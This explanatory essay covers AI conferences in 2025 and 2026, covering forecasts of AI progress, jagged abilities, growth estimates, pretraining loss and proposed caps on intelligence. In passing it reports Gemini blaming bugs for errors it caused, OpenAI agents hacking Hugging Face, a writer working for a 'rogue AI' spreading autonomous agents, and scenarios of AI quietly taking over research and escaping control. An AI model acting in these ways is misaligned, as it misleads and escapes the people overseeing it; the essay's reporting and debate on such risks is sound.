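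At the 2025 meeting, attendees put pins in a board to show where they thought AI belonged on a "technological Richter scale". Cars, electricity and the internet were in the high 8s, fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press were around 9, and the rise of the human species was a 10. Most of the dozens of pins were around 10, a handful were around 9, and a few people thought AI would be bigger than the rise of humanity. Mowshowitz took the pins as median predictions, so many of the people who placed them presumably also saw some chance of a smaller effect.

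He noticed a lone pin in the high 8s. The person who set up the board then explained in the comments that it wasn't a vote. They had placed starter pins at 8, 9 and 10 to show people how to answer, wrongly guessing that some attendees would go lower, but nobody else chose 8.

The correction makes the result even more lopsided, but the vote was a weak survey. Only dozens of the about 350 attendees voted, and they did so in public, on a board where the starter pins suggested a range of answers. Sayash Kapoor, whose "normal technology" view would put AI at about 8, spoke at the conference but apparently left no pin there.

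Other boards had questions about hopes and fears. Loss of control was an especially common fear, and almost everyone asked to choose between misalignment and misuse said both worried them.

### Futures in which AI stops improving

Many of the sessions didn't reflect the expectation that AI would be as big as the rise of humanity, even if most attendees held it. Mowshowitz came across discussions of jobs, privacy, democracy and fair access to AI in which people seemed to assume that AI would stall not far above its present level. They almost never said so or gave a reason. He thought such discussions could help build intuition, but that the future they described almost certainly wouldn't happen.

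He saw some of this in a talk by Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who was giving his own views. Mowshowitz thought the talk was full of good ideas and recommended it. Achiam mostly assumed that alignment had been solved, which Mowshowitz accepted because Achiam stated the assumption openly. Mowshowitz objected to the unstated assumption that AI's abilities would stop short of causing bigger problems. Achiam promised to deal with this in a longer essay.

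Pariser's notes suggest that the complaint was partly unfair. At a panel on democracy, he heard about a system that warns human rights lawyers in the Philippines of events that tend to lead to killings, and about software that makes government contracts in Ukraine harder to corrupt. Both are worth having whether or not AI stalls. He also watched Kapoor and *AI 2027*'s lead author look for common ground. They agreed that within a year AI might handle coding tasks four times as large on its own, but disagreed about whether it would go on to improve itself. So Kapoor wasn't assuming that AI progress would stall, though Mowshowitz's criticism still applies to speakers who never said what they expected.

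### Has AI spending overtaken the cautious growth forecasts?

Mowshowitz had a more specific complaint about economists. He wrote that people who stress bottlenecks expect AI to add at most 0.5 or 1 percentage point to growth each year. He thought spending on AI infrastructure had already overtaken those forecasts, and he couldn't remember a single growth sceptic admitting it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas had published a similarly cautious forecast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised its baseline in his newsletter issue *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), writing that AI would contribute a few fractions of a percentage point to GDP.

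Spending and GDP are different things, however. Much of the equipment in a data centre may come from abroad, and imports don't count towards GDP. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, for example, and $70 billion of that buys imported equipment, the direct addition to GDP is:

$100 billion − $70 billion = $30 billion

So a huge investment doesn't by itself show that the forecasts were too low. The cautious forecasts are also mostly about how much annual economic growth will rise once people use AI to produce more, while Mowshowitz was talking about spending.

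His remark was a weak objection to forecasts about productivity, because a company can build a data centre that never makes anyone more productive. His own larger expectations depend on much more capable AI. Pariser reported that even the *AI 2027* team weren't confident that AI would contribute 1 per cent of GDP by 2028.

### Toner on uneven abilities

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at CSET, Georgetown University's policy research centre, gave a better-developed argument for expecting AI to keep having weaknesses. AI is "jagged", meaning it can be superb at one task and poor at another that seems no harder to a person. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* described models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. In another case, Google's Gemini sold merchandise online, then blamed bugs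 for problems it had mostly caused by clicking in the wrong place.

Toner thought this unevenness might last. Developers can train a model very effectively on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy worked. Some jobs also depend on knowledge that is hard to give a model. One of her colleagues manages grants through several awkward university systems, with sometimes outdated guidance, and has to know whom to ask for an exception. Other jobs involve opponents trying to trick the AI, or physical work such as her husband's tinkering in his chemistry lab.

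Toner compared the transition to hot and cold fluids mixing. The temperature eventually evens out, but the currents before then can be violent. Similarly, the order in which AI gains its abilities affects who gains power and who gets hurt. She added that AI could still eventually overtake people at most or all tasks, and could be very disruptive before then.

Mowshowitz agreed that jaggedness was mostly good news and could provide more time, but he doubted it would provide as much as people hoped, because he expected the weak areas to keep improving too. He wrote that the curves people draw are too smooth, but he thought the fluid metaphor, though gorgeous, had the opposite flaw. He considered adopting her habit of talking about the time until things get "crazy" instead of the time until AGI. Their views are fairly close, since both expect the gaps to narrow and they differ mainly over how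 long that will take.

### Lambert and the automation of research

Nathan Lambert disagreed with Mowshowitz about takeoff. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve*, he predicted that within three to seven years AI could fully do the job of a research engineer, who builds and tests a scientist's ideas. He did not expect AI to fully replace the scientists within five to ten years, and he was confident there would be no singularity, in which progress keeps accelerating because humans no longer slow it down.

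Lambert's reasons were practical. He argued that AI has to outperform a person who is using AI, which is harder than outperforming the person alone, and that computing power is expensive and limited. Scientists would be able to test ideas much faster, but they wouldn't have good ones much more often, and they would still have to persuade colleagues to back them. At dinner Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, suggested that Lambert expected better tools to be offset by the growing difficulty of scaling, leaving progress roughly linear. Lambert thought this left out part of his argument, that the systems themselves keep getting more complicated, which slows everything down.

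Mowshowitz considered it possible but unlikely that these obstacles would be decisive. He thought such forecasts don't account for how much everything speeds up once AI does most of the engineering. That is a fair point about engineering obstacles, though it doesn't show that AI will produce better ideas.

Lambert and Mowshowitz had opposite impressions of the conference. The poll supports Lambert, who wrote that "everyone here is totally convinced that AGI is coming soon", but Mowshowitz may still be right about what many attendees assumed when they talked about policy.

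Some evidence from late 2026 that bears on the argument concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further to be useful. If the model gives probability p to the piece of text that comes next, its loss on that piece is −log(p). The published figure is an average of these losses. OpenAI released figures for 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

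This seems to count against a forecast of steady progress, but it doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. If so, the loss would have dropped sharply even without AI researchers. gw didn't claim to know that this was right, but said METR should have considered it.

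METR also evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these abilities are improving fast and getting harder to measure. These findings don't show whether AI can supply the new ideas that Lambert expects to keep coming from scientists.

Lambert has since conceded some ground to the other side. He introduced a later *Interconnects* essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, by saying that talk of a fast takeoff has elements of truth and that AI tools are abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs.

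### Clark's fear and deepfates's lack of it

In the closing talk, Jack Clark compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light, except that this time the shapes really are creatures. He said that AI systems were already improving parts of their successors, and that he could not rule out that they would one day want to decide how those successors were designed. He asked the public to force companies like his to publish what they knew about job losses, harm to children and misaligned systems.

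The first questioner asked Clark why he was building these things if he was so afraid. According to Pariser, Clark answered that Anthropic had to be at the frontier to understand the dangers and reveal them, so that governments would act. Pariser found him sincere but compared the plan to founding an oil company in order to be open about the harm oil does. He doubted that investors would leave the plan alone once Anthropic had raised the $100 billion or so it would need.

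Mowshowitz thought the talk was excellent. He respected Clark for sticking to his timelines even when it was bad strategy, though he considered them too short. But he complained that at other times Clark and Anthropic's policy team go into an "Official Mode" and hedge. He accepted that Anthropic has to balance honest advocacy for good policy against the risk of angering the White House, but thought it did so inefficiently, sometimes provoking the government and sometimes staying quiet, with little benefit either way. He gave no examples, so it is hard to judge whether he was right.

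The sharpest disagreement came from deepfates, a pseudonymous writer who told people at the conference about working for a rogue AI and building technology to help autonomous agents spread. People usually responded with polite confusion. Deepfates found it unreal that everyone was talking about the end of the world while behaving as they would at any other conference.

Mowshowitz concluded from deepfates's online posts, presumably without a conversation, that deepfates was content for AIs to take over and rather disdainful of anyone who objected. He cited this as a strong disagreement that was present at the conference but that nobody discussed. He also thought polite confusion was about the best response deepfates could hope for. One of his readers disagreed and suggested asking deepfates why, then asking for the reasons behind those reasons, and perhaps offering a trade.

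Mowshowitz saw few debates about doom and had no interest in them. He missed one that he had expected to be funny and one-sided, in which AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and journalist Timothy B. Lee debated whether AI agents will be hard to control. Pariser attended and thought Lee argued patiently and convincingly that intelligence alone wouldn't let an AI take over a chaotic world, especially with other AIs watching it.

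### October 2026: shorter timelines and a cap on intelligence

In 2025 Mowshowitz noted that many of the most aggressive timelines were getting longer. Pariser had the impression then that AI able to improve itself was at least a few years away. A year later, most people he spoke to thought self-improvement would begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed. Pariser described the third meeting as warm on the surface, with dread "bordering on panic" underneath.

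One panel opened with a scenario for 2027 in which AI agents write most of the code early in the year, run most of the experiments by midyear and set the research agenda by the end, without anyone ever deciding to hand over control. A friend at a major lab told Pariser that the labs had plans for keeping AI under control for the next 14 months and no reasonable plans after that.

Toner's view, or at least her emphasis, had also shifted. She described a "minimum viable superintelligence", which would still have jagged abilities but could work alone for long periods, keep learning and delegate to many copies of itself. It might still be bad at braiding a child's hair, she said, but perhaps that wouldn't matter. She thought it might take five to ten years, which was slow compared with what others there expected.

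In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Casey Newton (2026) wrote that he heard several speakers propose a limit on how intelligent future systems may become. He couldn't name them because the sessions were under the Chatham House Rule. He also disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. He saw two reasons for the new urgency: OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had published accounts of their progress towards AI that trains its successors.

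The speakers gave few details. Newton suggested that a cap might restrict the use of advanced models in AI research, the computing power available to a system or the number of copies it can run. No single lab or country could impose such a cap, nobody has the means to enforce one, and the American government opposes the idea. A cap would also mean giving up some of AI's benefits, whereas the steps people could agree on in 2025 required little sacrifice. Mowshowitz had warned that this kind of trade-off was coming.

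The next month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more concrete version. Labs would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz called loss a good candidate for one of the measures used to set such limits, and thanked OpenAI for publishing its figures even though doing so put it at a real disadvantage.

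Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a lab could stay under the limit and still make its models more capable.
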